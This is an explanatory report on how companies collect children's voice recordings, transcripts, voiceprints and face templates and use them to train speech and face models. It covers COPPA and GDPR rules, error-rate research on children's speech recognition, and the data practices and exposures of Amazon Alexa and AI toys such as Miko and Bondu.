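# Children's Voice and Biometric Data as Training Material for AI Models

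## What counts as a child's voice or biometric data?

A child's voice data are recordings of the child speaking and anything software computes from them. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour that can be used to recognise that person, such as a numerical description of a face. Companies collect both from children through smart speakers, toys, school software and social platforms. Some use the data to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A speech recogniser learns to turn sound into text this way.

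The main US law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It covers companies whose websites, apps or connected devices are directed to children under 13, or who know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These companies must notify a parent and obtain verifiable parental consent (permission given in a way reasonably designed to ensure it comes from the parent) before they collect, use or disclose the information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act and writes the detailed regulation under it, the COPPA Rule. The FTC last amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes (FTC, 2025).

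The European counterpart is informally called GDPR-K, meaning the parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that concern children, above all Article 8. Where an online service relies on consent to handle a child's data, Article 8 requires a parent or guardian to give or authorise it if the child is under 16. Member states may lower that age, but not below 13. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation and issue joint guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has its own regulator.

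Under either law, a recording of a child raises two questions. The first is whether the company that holds it may use it for training. The second is what must happen to a model already trained on it if the company later has to delete the recording, either because a parent asks or because the company never had permission. The answers depend on which piece of data is in question, since a single sentence spoken to a smart speaker produces several.

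### From the wake word to the training set

When a six-year-old says "Alexa, tell me a joke" to an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, the microphone is already on. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), a device in standby holds a few seconds of sound in a buffer and sends nothing out. Software on the speaker compares the sound with the pattern of the wake word and computes a confidence score. When the score passes a threshold, the speaker starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers.

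If the threshold is high, the speaker misses people who did say the wake word, and if it is low, the speaker responds to the television. The EDPB notes that developers tend to choose a low threshold and run a second, stricter check on the server. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe the same arrangement and give "Alex" as an example of a word that can trigger a false start. If the server does not confirm the wake word, Amazon ends the stream, but by then it has received some audio. Even when the activation is correct, the stream includes a fraction of a second of audio from before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Alexa devices have sent all their recordings to the cloud since 28 March 2025, as Reid (2025) reported in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon*. Some devices can still handle simple requests offline,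 such as switching on a light, but Amazon receives those recordings once the connection returns.

On the server, software transcribes the sound into text and works out what the user wants. Engineers call this an intention and its details slots. Here the intention is to hear a joke, and "about dinosaurs" would fill a slot. If another company's app supplies the joke, that company receives the content of the request but not the recording. The server then produces an answer and converts it into synthetic speech, which the speaker plays before returning to standby.

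Amazon needs a child's recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, such as one for a joke, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), which opened a lawsuit against the company. Anything Amazon does with the recording afterwards serves some other purpose. The FTC says the company kept an audio file and a text file of each request and linked both to a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender. More than 800,000 children had such profiles. Today an account holder can have Amazon delete recordings automatically after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save them at all. If recordings aren't saved, Amazon still keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that conversation. In its *Children's Privacy Disclosure*, updated in April 2026, Amazon promises to process a child's recording without storing it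 if a parent has not given permission.

A stored recording can also be sent to a human reviewer. Amazon says that people check "an extremely small sample" of interactions, and gives the example of a customer who asked for the weather in Austin when the software heard Boston. If the software transcribed the child's "joke" as "yolk", a reviewer would listen to the recording and type the right word, producing a pair of audio and correct text. Speech recognisers train on such pairs. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a user says the same command three times because the assistant keeps failing, and all three recordings go to reviewers and then into the training set. The software's failures are more useful to a developer than its successes, because each one shows something the software cannot yet do. Amazon states that it uses recordings and transcripts from its children's service to train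 its models to understand children better.

### Recording, transcript, features and voiceprint

A voice recording is stored audio that includes the child's words and accent, the sound of the room and anyone else who was talking. A transcript holds only the words, which may include a name or a school, but nobody can recover the sound of the child's voice from it. A company can delete the recording and keep the transcript, as the FTC alleged Amazon did until mid-2019 when parents asked it to delete their children's recordings.

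Before a speech recogniser processes a recording, software typically cuts the audio into slices a few hundredths of a second long and calculates how much energy each slice has at each frequency, producing a grid of numbers called acoustic features. The grid preserves more than the words, because a voice also carries signs of the speaker's sex, age and stress level, all of which the EDPB mentions. A finer grid preserves more. Detailed features retain much of the child's voice even if the developer deletes the audio, but average loudness alone contains almost nothing that could identify anyone. The FTC first proposed to treat all "data derived from voice data" as personal information, then dropped the phrase because it might cover data that cannot identify a child, and named voiceprints instead.

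A voiceprint is a set of numbers that describes how one person sounds, so that software can recognise them again. During enrolment, software computes a voiceprint from samples of the person's speech and stores it. When someone later speaks, the software computes a new voiceprint and compares the two. Parents can enrol a child by following Amazon's *Create an Alexa Voice ID for Your Child*. Amazon calls the numbers behind a voice ID an "acoustic model", keeps them in its cloud and deletes them if 18 months pass without a match. The EDPB recommended that companies create, store and match voiceprints only on the device.

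Speech researchers have objected to the suggestion, in the word "voiceprint", that a voice is as fixed as a fingerprint. ISCA SIG-SPSC, a specialist group on security and privacy in speech technology, pointed out in its *Comments to the EDPB Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants* that recognition methods use probabilistic models of the range of sounds a speaker typically makes. A match is therefore a likelihood, and a system can mistake one sister for another.

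The EDPB gives two answers in the same document on whether voice data is always biometric. One passage calls it "inherently biometric". A footnote applies the GDPR's test for photographs, which become biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification. The footnote fits the GDPR's own definition better. On that reading, a collection of children's recordings is personal data but does not yet fall under the stricter European rules for biometric identification, although whoever holds the recordings could compute voiceprints from them in a few hours. The US COPPA Rule, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), lists voiceprints and audio files of a child's voice as separate items, and both count as personal information.

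### What training does to the weights

The last object is the trained model. A speech recogniser is essentially a very long calculation that turns acoustic features into text. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by during that calculation, and a large model has millions or billions of them. Before training, the weights are more or less random, so the output is nonsense.

Training corrects them one small step at a time. The developer's software runs the features of "tell me a joke" through the model, compares the output with the text that the reviewer typed, and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the error. It then calculates for every weight how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger (the slope), and moves the weight the other way:

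new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If a weight is 0.500, the slope is 0.3 and the step size is 0.01 (all invented figures), the child's recording moves the weight to 0.497. The next recording, from another household, moves it to 0.499. In practice, developers average the slopes over a batch of recordings before each step, and training takes a great many steps. By the end, every weight reflects a vast number of recordings, and no weight corresponds to a single child.

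When the parent deletes the recording, the weight stays at 0.499, because the model does not consult the audio files when it runs. An engineer cannot just add the child's 0.003 back to undo the recording's effect. The software calculated the second household's slope at 0.497, where the child's recording had left the weight, so without that recording, that slope and every later one would have been different. Some models also store particular training examples closely enough for an outsider to extract them, which researchers call memorisation.

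Amazon tells its customers that after deletion it "may continue to retain and use the systems trained on your data". In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took a similar view of cases where a user withdraws consent. It said the company must stop using the data for further training but need not delete the model it has already trained. The board also warned that attackers can sometimes recover personal information from models, and told companies to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

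Faces follow the same pattern, with a photograph in place of the recording. Software uses the photograph to compute a face template, a list of numbers that describes one face closely enough to find it again. Amazon's Echo devices with cameras offer this as "visual ID", which parents can set up for a child. Amazon describes a visual ID as a "numeric representation" of facial characteristics. The software that computes the template is itself a model, which its developers trained on many people's faces. Deleting a visual ID also deletes the images used to create it, and the device stops recognising the child. But if the developers had trained the model on her photographs, its weights would still reflect them, and the model could compute a new template from any later picture of her.

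### Why children's data are a special case

A child's face or voice can't be replaced the way a leaked password can. The FTC gave this as a principal reason for adding biometric identifiers to the COPPA Rule in 2025, saying such data could identify a child "for the rest of their life". That is plainly right for DNA and fingerprints but probably too strong for a young child's voice. Voices deepen and faces lengthen as children grow, and a voiceprint taken at six may match poorly at sixteen. Amazon updates its acoustic models over time, which would limit this mismatch for a child who keeps using its device. The original recording, however, stays the same. The rule has covered files containing a child's image or voice since 2013, when the FTC cited their "very personal nature".

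Consent is another difficulty. An adult who dislikes what a company does with recordings can switch the speaker off, but a six-year-old does not know the recordings exist. The law gives the decision to a parent, who typically makes it once, on a phone, while setting up the device. The child has no say in the decision and lives with the result for longer than the parent does.

A parent can consent only for their own child, but a smart speaker in a kitchen also picks up siblings, cousins and visiting friends. To single out one child's voice, the software has to measure the other voices nearby too. A visitor may therefore undergo biometric comparison without knowing it, as the EDPB points out, and without their parents' agreement.

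Companies cannot always tell which recordings are of children. An Amazon Echo provides Amazon's children's service when a parent has turned it on for the device or when the software recognises an enrolled child's voice. In the first case, everyone who uses the speaker gets the children's service, including adults. Amazon says that if the service is off and the software fails to recognise the child's voice, the child gets the ordinary Alexa without parental controls. If Amazon sorts its stored recordings by the same signals, a search for every child's voice in a training set would include some adults and miss some children.

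## Why do developers want recordings of children?

Most speech recognisers learn mainly from adult speech and make far more mistakes with children. Training on children's speech reduces those mistakes, which is why the US government could call children's recordings valuable to Amazon in its lawsuit over Alexa. Instead of taking recordings from customers, developers can use speech that researchers have collected with parents' permission, or software that can now imitate children's speech. The practical question is how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

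The usual measure of accuracy is word error rate. Someone types out what the speaker really said, and software lines that text up with the recogniser's output. It then counts the words that the recogniser replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a child says "tell me a joke about dinosaurs" and the output is "tell me yolk about the dinosaurs". "Yolk" has replaced "joke", "a" is missing and "the" is extra, so there are three errors in six words, an error rate of 50%. The rate can pass 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz give an example in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, a report on a 2026 competition to build recognisers for children. A child said "firetruck" and the output was "why do not you wear", which is one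 substitution and four insertions for one spoken word, or 500%. The error rate also counts all words equally, so in the dinosaur example the extra "the" counts as much as the lost "joke", although only the lost "joke" would spoil the request.

### Why adult-trained recognisers fail on children

A speech recogniser that has learned from adult voices may mistake a child's vowel for a different one, because a child's shorter vocal tract resonates at higher frequencies. The throat and mouth behave roughly like a tube closed at one end, whose lowest resonant frequency is the speed of sound divided by four times its length. This gives about 500 hertz for a man's vocal tract of 17 cm and about 700 for a child's of 12 cm. Listeners tell vowels apart by these resonances, which speech scientists call formants, so the same vowel fills different cells of the acoustic feature grid when a child says it.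 A child's higher pitch also makes the formants harder to locate, because it spaces the frequencies in the voice further apart and leaves software fewer points to work from.

Children also pronounce words in ways that few adults do, such as "eye doh-noh" for "I don't know", and often pronounce the same word differently each time. Their grammar can cause errors too, because speech recognisers use the words that usually follow each other, as well as the audio, to work out what was said. A model trained on adult language will tend to transcribe a child's "a elephant" as "an elephant". That correction is harmless in a voice assistant but not in a reading tutor, which has to catch the child's mistakes. All of this changes from year to year, so a model that works for nine-year-olds may not work for five-year-olds.

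*Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025) tested four automatic speech recognition (ASR) models on two collections of children's speech to find out which of these causes matters most. The researchers drew a diagram of which factors influence which, then estimated the strength of each link. The estimates depend on this diagram, which was based on earlier knowledge and not derived from the data. Age and the number of words in a recording had the largest effects, followed by background noise and pronunciation ability. Further training on children's speech made the models less sensitive to age and pronunciation, but the effect of the number of words persisted. This matters for voice assistants because children often speak to them in very short phrases.

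### How large the gap is

The fairest comparison is between an adult and a child in the same recording, because they share a room and microphone. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using the larger version of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available recogniser, after training it further on conversations between children and adults. When three- to five-year-olds played or told stories with an adult, the error rate was 48.4% for the children and 19.8% for the adults. In clinical interviews with children aged 3 to 13, it was 35.0% for the children and 8.4% for the adults. These figures also count words that the software attributed to the wrong speaker. Most of the children in the interviews had autism or another diagnosis, and the error rate was higher for those with more severe symptoms, so age alone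 does not explain the gap in the interviews.

Other recordings show smaller differences between adults and children. The review *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites one collection with 12% error for adults and 18% for children aged 3 to 5, and another with almost equal rates of 14.7% and 15.0%. In recordings from American homes where children wore head-mounted cameras, however, error ranged from 21% to 111% for children, highest for the youngest, and from 30% to 37% for adults. Recording conditions can matter as much as age. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) reports error rates of 5% to 24% for Dutch children in almost noise-free recordings, and 70% to 111% for the same models on a noisy collection in which the children also made more reading mistakes.

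In *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, Li (2026) tested Parakeet, a general speech recogniser from the chip company Nvidia, before any extra training. It got 58.2% of words wrong at ages 3 to 4, 34.2% at 5 to 7 and 14.7% at 8 to 11. The rate rose to 41.1% from age 12, but those recordings consist of single words from pronunciation tests, which give a recogniser no context. Leading recognisers get less than 10% of adults' words wrong, according to Flasterstein and colleagues. Studies from 2020 to 2022, which The Learning Agency reviews in *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap*, also found a large gap, with error rates of around 35% for four- to six-year-olds and 5% for adults.

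### What training on children's speech changes

Developers usually make a speech recogniser for children by fine-tuning a general model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of children's recordings, rather than building one from scratch. Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on children aged 7 to 12 telling stories from pictures, and separately on My Science Tutor (MyST), a collection of American pupils talking with a virtual tutor. Li kept Parakeet's 600 million weights unchanged and trained about 6 million new ones in small added layers. Both tested their models on children from the same collections whose recordings were not used in training.

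Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *CHILDES-Aligned*. They fine-tuned three models on recordings from CHILDES, an archive of conversations between children and adults, and tested them on four unrelated collections. The table includes their results on one of these, OGI Kids, which is mostly children reading aloud.

| Model | Children's speech used for fine-tuning | Tested on | Error before | Error after | Source |
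|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 9.5 hours of picture stories | Same collection | 19.8% | 8.8% | Goodarzi and colleagues |
| Whisper-small | 168 hours of MyST | Same collection | 22.2% | 14.6% | Goodarzi and colleagues |
| Parakeet | 288 hours from many collections | Same collections | 23.8% | 12.5% | Li |
| Whisper | 283 hours of CHILDES | OGI Kids | 69.3% | 24.2% | Zheng and colleagues |
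| Parakeet | 283 hours of CHILDES | OGI Kids | 18.3% | 17.1% | Zheng and colleagues |

The last two rows suggest that newer general models have closed part of the gap without special training. Averaged over the four collections, fine-tuning cut Whisper's error by 19.5% of its starting value but Parakeet's by only 3.6%.

Children's recordings also seem to help most when they resemble the speech the model will later have to recognise. Training on the picture stories more than halved Whisper-small's error on other picture stories, but lowered its error on MyST only from 22.2% to 21.7%. Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuning could even raise error. They trained Whisper on MyST, which records pupils in grades 3 to 5, and tested it on a different collection. Error fell from 84.6% to 62.8% for kindergartners but rose in every other grade, including from 17.5% to 31.7% in grade 4. In *Self-Supervised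 Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025), 161 hours of English speech from MyST helped a recogniser of French children's speech less than adult read speech did.

The best technical reason for a company to want its own customers' recordings is that they were made in the conditions where its product will be used. A child shouting at a smart speaker across a kitchen, for example, doesn't sound much like a pupil wearing a headset.

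Broader collections can partly make up for that mismatch. For the 2026 competition, the data-science company DrivenData assembled more than 515 hours of transcribed speech from several partners. The winners' error rates were less than half those of Whisper and KidWhisper, a version of Whisper tuned for children. Some of that gain came from starting with a newer model. The first-placed entrant had an error rate of 23.5% with Parakeet and 19.8% with the newer model, Qwen3-ASR, before combining several versions. DrivenData later trained the winning approach on more data and released the resulting model. According to DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*, it gets 31% of words wrong at ages 3 to 4, 11% at 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11 and 5% from age 12.

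The best entries cost an estimated $50 to $250 in computing. At that price, recordings are harder to get than computing power. Entrants could have used outside data, but the winners relied almost entirely on the data DrivenData supplied. Flasterstein and colleagues attribute this to a lack of good labelled child speech elsewhere.

The shortage is worse for very young children and for smaller languages. *BabAR* (2026) describes a model that transcribes young children's individual speech sounds. Its error rate is about 42%, compared with more than 120% for general systems on the same recordings and under 10% for comparable systems on clear adult speech. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut the error rate from 56% to 29% for children under 10 reading aloud in Bambara, a language of Mali. That result is based on 93 utterances,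 and the classroom trials that followed included only readers aged 10 or older.

### Recordings collected with consent

*My Science Tutor (MyST)* (Pradhan, Cole and Ward, 2024) describes a collection of children's speech made with proper permission. The collection contains 393 hours of speech from 1,371 pupils, most aged 8 to 11. The pupils wore headsets and held down the space bar while they answered the tutor's questions about magnets or soil. A university review board approved a consent form for parents and an assent form for the children. Both forms explicitly allowed the researchers to distribute the speech and transcripts without names, and the team checked by hand that it had both forms for every child in the release.

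Anyone may use MyST for non-commercial purposes under a Creative Commons licence that requires them to give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. Companies need a separate commercial licence, and Pradhan, Cole and Ward (2023) reported that ten organisations had bought one. This gives companies a lawful but narrow supply of children's speech. All the pupils came from one school district in Colorado, and only about 45% of the utterances have transcripts. The researchers did not record any pupil's age, gender or first language, so developers can't use MyST to check whether a speech recogniser works worse for children who speak another language at home.

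Parents' consent can also become outdated. The MyST project ran from 2007 to 2019, and its consent forms covered distribution of the recordings. In 2026, Goodarzi and colleagues cloned the voices of 80 MyST pupils to generate new speech, a use few parents could have imagined when they signed.

CHILDES is broader. The portion that Zheng and colleagues released contains 413 hours from 50 English-language collections, with children from six months to 14 years old. The archive belongs to TalkBank, and researchers who contribute data warrant on its contributor form that participants agreed to make their data available "to researchers". That doesn't obviously cover a company training a commercial product. Most of the other commonly used collections are small and contain children reading aloud in English. CMU Kids, for example, has 9 hours from 76 children.

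Private collections have a different drawback, which is that outsiders cannot repeat the work. Pradhan and colleagues give the example of a 2015 recogniser for children whose training data is not generally available to others.

### How close the substitutes come

The most direct recent test used synthetic speech. Goodarzi and colleagues gave a voice-cloning program one clip of about four seconds from each of 80 children and had it read out sentences from the same collection in each child's voice. Fine-tuning Whisper-small on 16.6 hours of this speech lowered its error on the picture stories from 19.8% to 16.4%, while 9.5 hours of real recordings lowered it to 8.8%. The synthetic speech therefore gave about 30% of the improvement that the real recordings gave. On MyST, it gave about 42%. Adding synthetic speech to the real picture-story recordings did not lower the error on those stories any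 further.

The method still needs recordings of real children, but clips from five of them worked nearly as well as clips from 80. The sentences mattered more than the voices. Fine-tuning on picture-story sentences synthesized in MyST pupils' voices gave an error of 17.7% on real picture stories. Using MyST sentences in the storytellers' voices gave an error of 24.5%, which was worse than no fine-tuning. A developer who gives up real audio therefore still wants transcripts of children's speech, which are also records of children. Developers also have to test on real speech, because the model that had a 16.4% error on real children's speech had a 2.1% error on synthetic children's speech.

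Altering adult speech is cheaper than recording children. Software raises the pitch of an adult recording and shifts its formants upwards to imitate a shorter vocal tract. It cannot supply a child's mispronunciations, grammar or hesitations, and the older results The Learning Agency reviews are consistent with this. With one formant-shifting method from 2022, the error was about 13% at ages 10 to 13 but still about 35% at ages 4 to 6. In the 2026 competition, entrants used pitch shifting to make more training data from the children's recordings they already had. Flasterstein and colleagues credit such alterations with the final advantage, though one winner of the prize for noisy classrooms used none.

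Federated training keeps a child's recordings on the device that captured them. As *Training Speech Recognition Models with Federated Learning* (2020) explains, a server sends the current model to many devices, and each device trains it on its own stored audio. The devices return only the changes to the weights, which the server combines before the next round. One weakness is that each device may hold audio from only a few speakers in one setting, perhaps two siblings in a kitchen, and training on such uneven data tends to produce a worse model. Another is that no person transcribes the recordings, so the software has to infer the correct words from something else.

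Federated training has had mixed results on general speech. *Federated Learning in ASR* (Yu, Freiwald and colleagues, 2021) reported only small improvements. *Federated Acoustic Modeling For Automatic Speech Recognition* (Cui, Lu and Kingsbury, 2021) reported that the method was effective on 1,150 hours of speech, and more so after adjusting for differences between the data holders. Neither experiment was designed to test children's speech, so it is unknown how closely federated training can match training on a central archive of children's recordings. Federated training removes the need for that archive, but the children's speech still changes the model's weights.

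Running a trained speech recogniser on the device is already practical. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) describes a smaller version of Whisper made for this purpose using MyST. A product built this way could answer a child without sending audio off the device, but its developer would receive no new training data from its use.

Small sets of real recordings come closest. Wizwand's leaderboard *Child Automatic Speech Recognition on MyST 1h* lists an error rate of 22.47% for WavLM, a speech model from Microsoft, after fine-tuning on one hour of MyST. Wizwand lists 13.27% for the same model after five hours and 11.95% after ten. Pradhan and colleagues reached 10.0% with a different model and all the transcribed training speech they could use. The first few hours bring most of the improvement, at least when the test recordings resemble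 the training recordings.

These results weaken the claim that a company must keep its customers' recordings to serve children well. A company could pay a few hundred families to use its speaker at home, with permission to record, and would get speech that matches the product as customers' recordings do. Based on the MyST figures, ten hours of this speech might provide most of the improvement. This is an inference, because none of the experiments compared customers' recordings with recruited volunteers'.

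The clearest advantage of a large archive of customers' recordings would be its variety, since it would include accents, disabilities and unusual situations that recordings of a few hundred families might not. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) reports that speech recognition accuracy can fall to between 50% and 60% for children with cerebral palsy whose speech is slurred or slow. But a company would have to find these children's recordings in its archive and have them transcribed before they were of much use. Flasterstein and colleagues recommend that developers collect or transcribe speech from the groups their models serve worst, including younger children and speakers of certain dialects.

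## Which products and datasets use children's voices and faces?

Amazon tells parents that it trains models on recordings from its children's service. Most makers of AI toys, which connect a plush animal or a small robot to a chatbot, instead say they delete the audio within moments, though they often keep a transcript. Companies that supply speech recognition for children's learning depend more on the audio, and some say it helps them improve their software. The other large source is the public web, where dataset builders have collected photographs and videos of children without asking their families.

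### What AI toys record and who receives it

An AI toy works much like a smart speaker, except that a large language model, usually another company's, writes the replies. The toy maker's server sends the model a prompt, which can contain much more than the child's latest question. The security researcher Joseph Thacker examined a toy called Bondu and found that its prompts included the child's profile and earlier conversations (*Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, 2026).

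Toys differ in when they record. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested several for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy, records only while the child holds down a button in its paw. Miko 3, a robot with a camera, starts recording after a wake word and continues for ten seconds after the child stops talking. Curio's Grok, a plush rocket unrelated to the chatbot of that name, records everything said near it whenever it is on. The testers discovered this when it joined in while they were talking to each other.

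Curio says it converts each recording to text, promptly deletes the audio and keeps the transcript for 90 days. It also names four outside companies that may collect or hold children's personal information: OpenAI, Perplexity, Microsoft's Azure speech service and Kids Web Services. Because Curio uses an outside service for transcription, Murray and colleagues think the audio probably leaves the toy before Curio deletes it. Curio's claim that it retains "zero audio data" could therefore be true even if a child's voice is sent to another company many times a day.

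The table compares four other toys. It is based on Miko's *Privacy Policy* (2026), Bondu's website and *Privacy Policy*, and the terms BabyMilu (2026) publishes for its talking toy. The only source for Kumma is the PIRG test.

| Toy | What it records | Outside companies that receive data | How long data are kept | What the company says about training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miko 3 | Voice, face and "emotional states" | Speech-to-text and other providers, unnamed | Audio: deleted after transcription. Transcripts: until account deletion. Biometric data: up to three years after last use | A child's personal data trains no AI model, but voice data may improve speech recognition | Miko |
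| Bondu | Voice | OpenAI and Google, whose models Thacker saw in use | Audio: not retained. Transcripts: may be retained | It does not train models on voice | Bondu; Thacker |
| BabyMilu | Voice | OpenAI; ElevenLabs, which gets only the text of replies | OpenAI keeps its copy for up to 30 days | OpenAI does not train on the data | BabyMilu |
| Kumma | Voice | Presumably the maker of whichever chatbot the buyer selects | PIRG found no policy | PIRG found no policy | Murray and colleagues |

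Kumma also started talking to the testers before anyone had asked for a parent's consent.

The phone apps that come with these toys can also collect data. Amir (2026), in *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users*, reported that they track users and may have more permissions than they should.

### What the toy makers' promises cover

Miko's terms are the most detailed of the four and the hardest to reconcile with each other. The company states in its retention schedule that a child's personal data "is not used for any AI model training", but earlier in the same document it reserves the right to use voice data "to improve our voice recognition software". Both could be true if the improvement happens on the robot, where Miko says it trains the wake-word detector. But the sentence about improvement directly follows one about audio sent to Miko, so a parent could reasonably read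 it as permission to train on the company's servers.

Miko's promise to delete the audio matters more in practice, because if the company does delete it as soon as it has the text, it has no recordings paired with transcripts left to train a speech recogniser on. The company also says it does not share the audio with third parties, yet it lists "providers of speech-to-text technologies" among the companies with which it may share any personal information.

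Transcripts last much longer. Miko keeps them "without Personal Data" until it deletes the account, which it does 24 months after the account becomes inactive. It defines an inactive account as one without a login for 24 months, so the policy, read literally, lets Miko keep transcripts for four years after the last login. A promise about personal data does not clearly cover a transcript from which the company has removed the child's name. Bondu's promise has a similar gap, because it rules out training on voice but does not cover what the company does with the text.

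The gap matters because a company that keeps only transcripts gives up the easiest way to identify a child but still has useful training data. Transcripts could help a toy maker tune a chatbot to the way children talk. They could also help with speech recognition, since the sentences mattered more than the voices when Goodarzi and colleagues trained a recogniser on cloned speech.

Miko says on its product website, "No facial recognition data stored", but its policy allows it to keep biometric data for up to three years. The robot probably stores the face template and Miko's servers do not, since Miko says its face training never leaves the device. If so, the website's wording is wrong, but keeping the template on the robot is fairly protective of privacy.

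BabyMilu sends data to OpenAI through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's model, and says that OpenAI does not train on that data. A parent cannot check this in OpenAI's *Privacy Policy*, which excludes API content and refers to OpenAI's agreements with its business customers. The protection therefore depends on a contract between the toy maker and OpenAI, to which the parent is not a party.

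Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) goes further than any of these documents, stating that many AI toy companies use children's conversations to improve AI models. The children's advocacy group tested Bondu, Miko 3 and Grem, another Curio toy, but did not name a company that does this. The claim may well be right, but the published documents show only that some companies' terms would allow it. In the group's poll of parents, 42% wanted an AI toy to save no data at all, 27% were comfortable with storage if they could view and delete the data, and 19% were comfortable only if the data stayed on the device.

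### Two exposures of children's conversations

In January 2026, a neighbour who had ordered two Bondu toys asked Thacker whether they were safe. Thacker's colleague Joel Margolis noticed an unfamiliar address in the security settings that Bondu's website sends to browsers. It led to a page where anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's administration panel, though Margolis had expected a portal for parents.

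The panel held transcripts of every conversation any child had had with the toy, apart from those that parents or staff had manually deleted.

It also showed children's names and birth dates, family members' names, and the goals parents had set for their child. The researchers could have restarted toys remotely or replaced their software. A separate flaw let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing its ID number. Senator Maggie Hassan (2026), who wrote to the company about the case, said more than 50,000 transcripts were exposed.

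Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes after Margolis sent his report and had fixed the flaws by the next day. It told the researchers that its logs showed no access except theirs. Thacker praised this response, but he also learned that the company's whole team had access to the data because everyone shared customer support work. Bondu's website had promised to limit access to "authorized core team members who need it". Thacker also credits Bondu with automatically deleting stored audio recordings after a set period. This appears to conflict with Bondu's statement that it does not retain any voice recordings, unless the period is very short or the practice has since changed.

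In the second case, staff of Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken replies. The files held Miko's side of thousands of conversations, and possibly tens of thousands, going back to December 2025, according to the senators' letter of 11 February, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026). 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) reports that the files often contained children's names. Miko's chief executive denied that there had been a breach or that the company stored children's recordings. But Miko took the files down after receiving the letter, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

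The denial about recordings fits the senators' account, since the voice in the files was the toy's. But a listener could infer much of what a child said from a reply that greets her by name and answers her question. The exposed material in both cases was text or synthetic speech, and neither account describes outsiders obtaining a child's own voice. Deleting audio quickly seems to have limited the damage. Neither exposure is evidence that the conversations were used to train AI models, although the stored conversations would be available for that purpose.

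### What officials have asked

Blackburn and Blumenthal first wrote to six toy makers in December 2025, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Miko replied, and its answers prompted the network test. In February, the senators asked Miko which AI models it uses, which companies receive its data, why it keeps biometric data for three years, and how it removes a child's data from backups and other companies' systems. They sent further letters to Curio and FoloToy, and in a follow-up letter published by Blackburn's office, they asked whether voice recordings leave the toy at all.

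Hassan asked Bondu how long it keeps transcripts and whether adults who used the toy as children can have their data deleted. Neither she nor the senators who wrote to Miko asked directly whether either company trains models on children's conversations. Answers were due in late February 2026. The letters are requests, so a company faces no automatic penalty for a vague answer.

The FTC can order companies to provide information for a study of their industry, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it used this power to order seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain, among other things, how they use personal information from conversations.

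Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reported in December that consumer groups were urging states to ban AI toys, partly because of privacy concerns. From 1 January, California will pause sales of chatbot toys for children under 16, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026). The pause would stop new toys from collecting data, but it would not by itself make companies delete the transcripts they already hold.

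### Software that listens to pupils read

A reading tutor has to catch a child's mistakes, so its developer has a stronger reason than a toy maker to want real recordings that include mistakes.

SoapBox Labs, an Irish company, makes speech recognition for children that other companies build into their reading products. Its *Privacy Policy* lists "Audio recordings which help us to build better speech technology" among the data the company may collect, along with children's ages and usernames. This wording is more direct than Miko's "may also use" because it describes the recordings as already contributing to improvement, though the policy does not identify which recordings went into which model.

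Parents may never see those terms, because the school chooses the reading product and the speech recogniser inside it may come from a company they have not heard of. US schools often consent on parents' behalf, on the understanding that the vendor will use the data only for education. It is debatable whether improving the vendor's software counts as education. A better recogniser marks the same pupils more fairly, but the vendor can also sell it to other customers, and the pupils who supplied the speech get nothing from those sales.

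Buddy.ai is an app for learning at home, in which children talk to an animated character, so the company deals with parents directly. Under Buddy.ai's *Privacy Policy*, if the parent consents, the app records only during specific voice exercises, and the company may use the recordings to improve its speech recognition. Deleting the account's data also removes the recordings.

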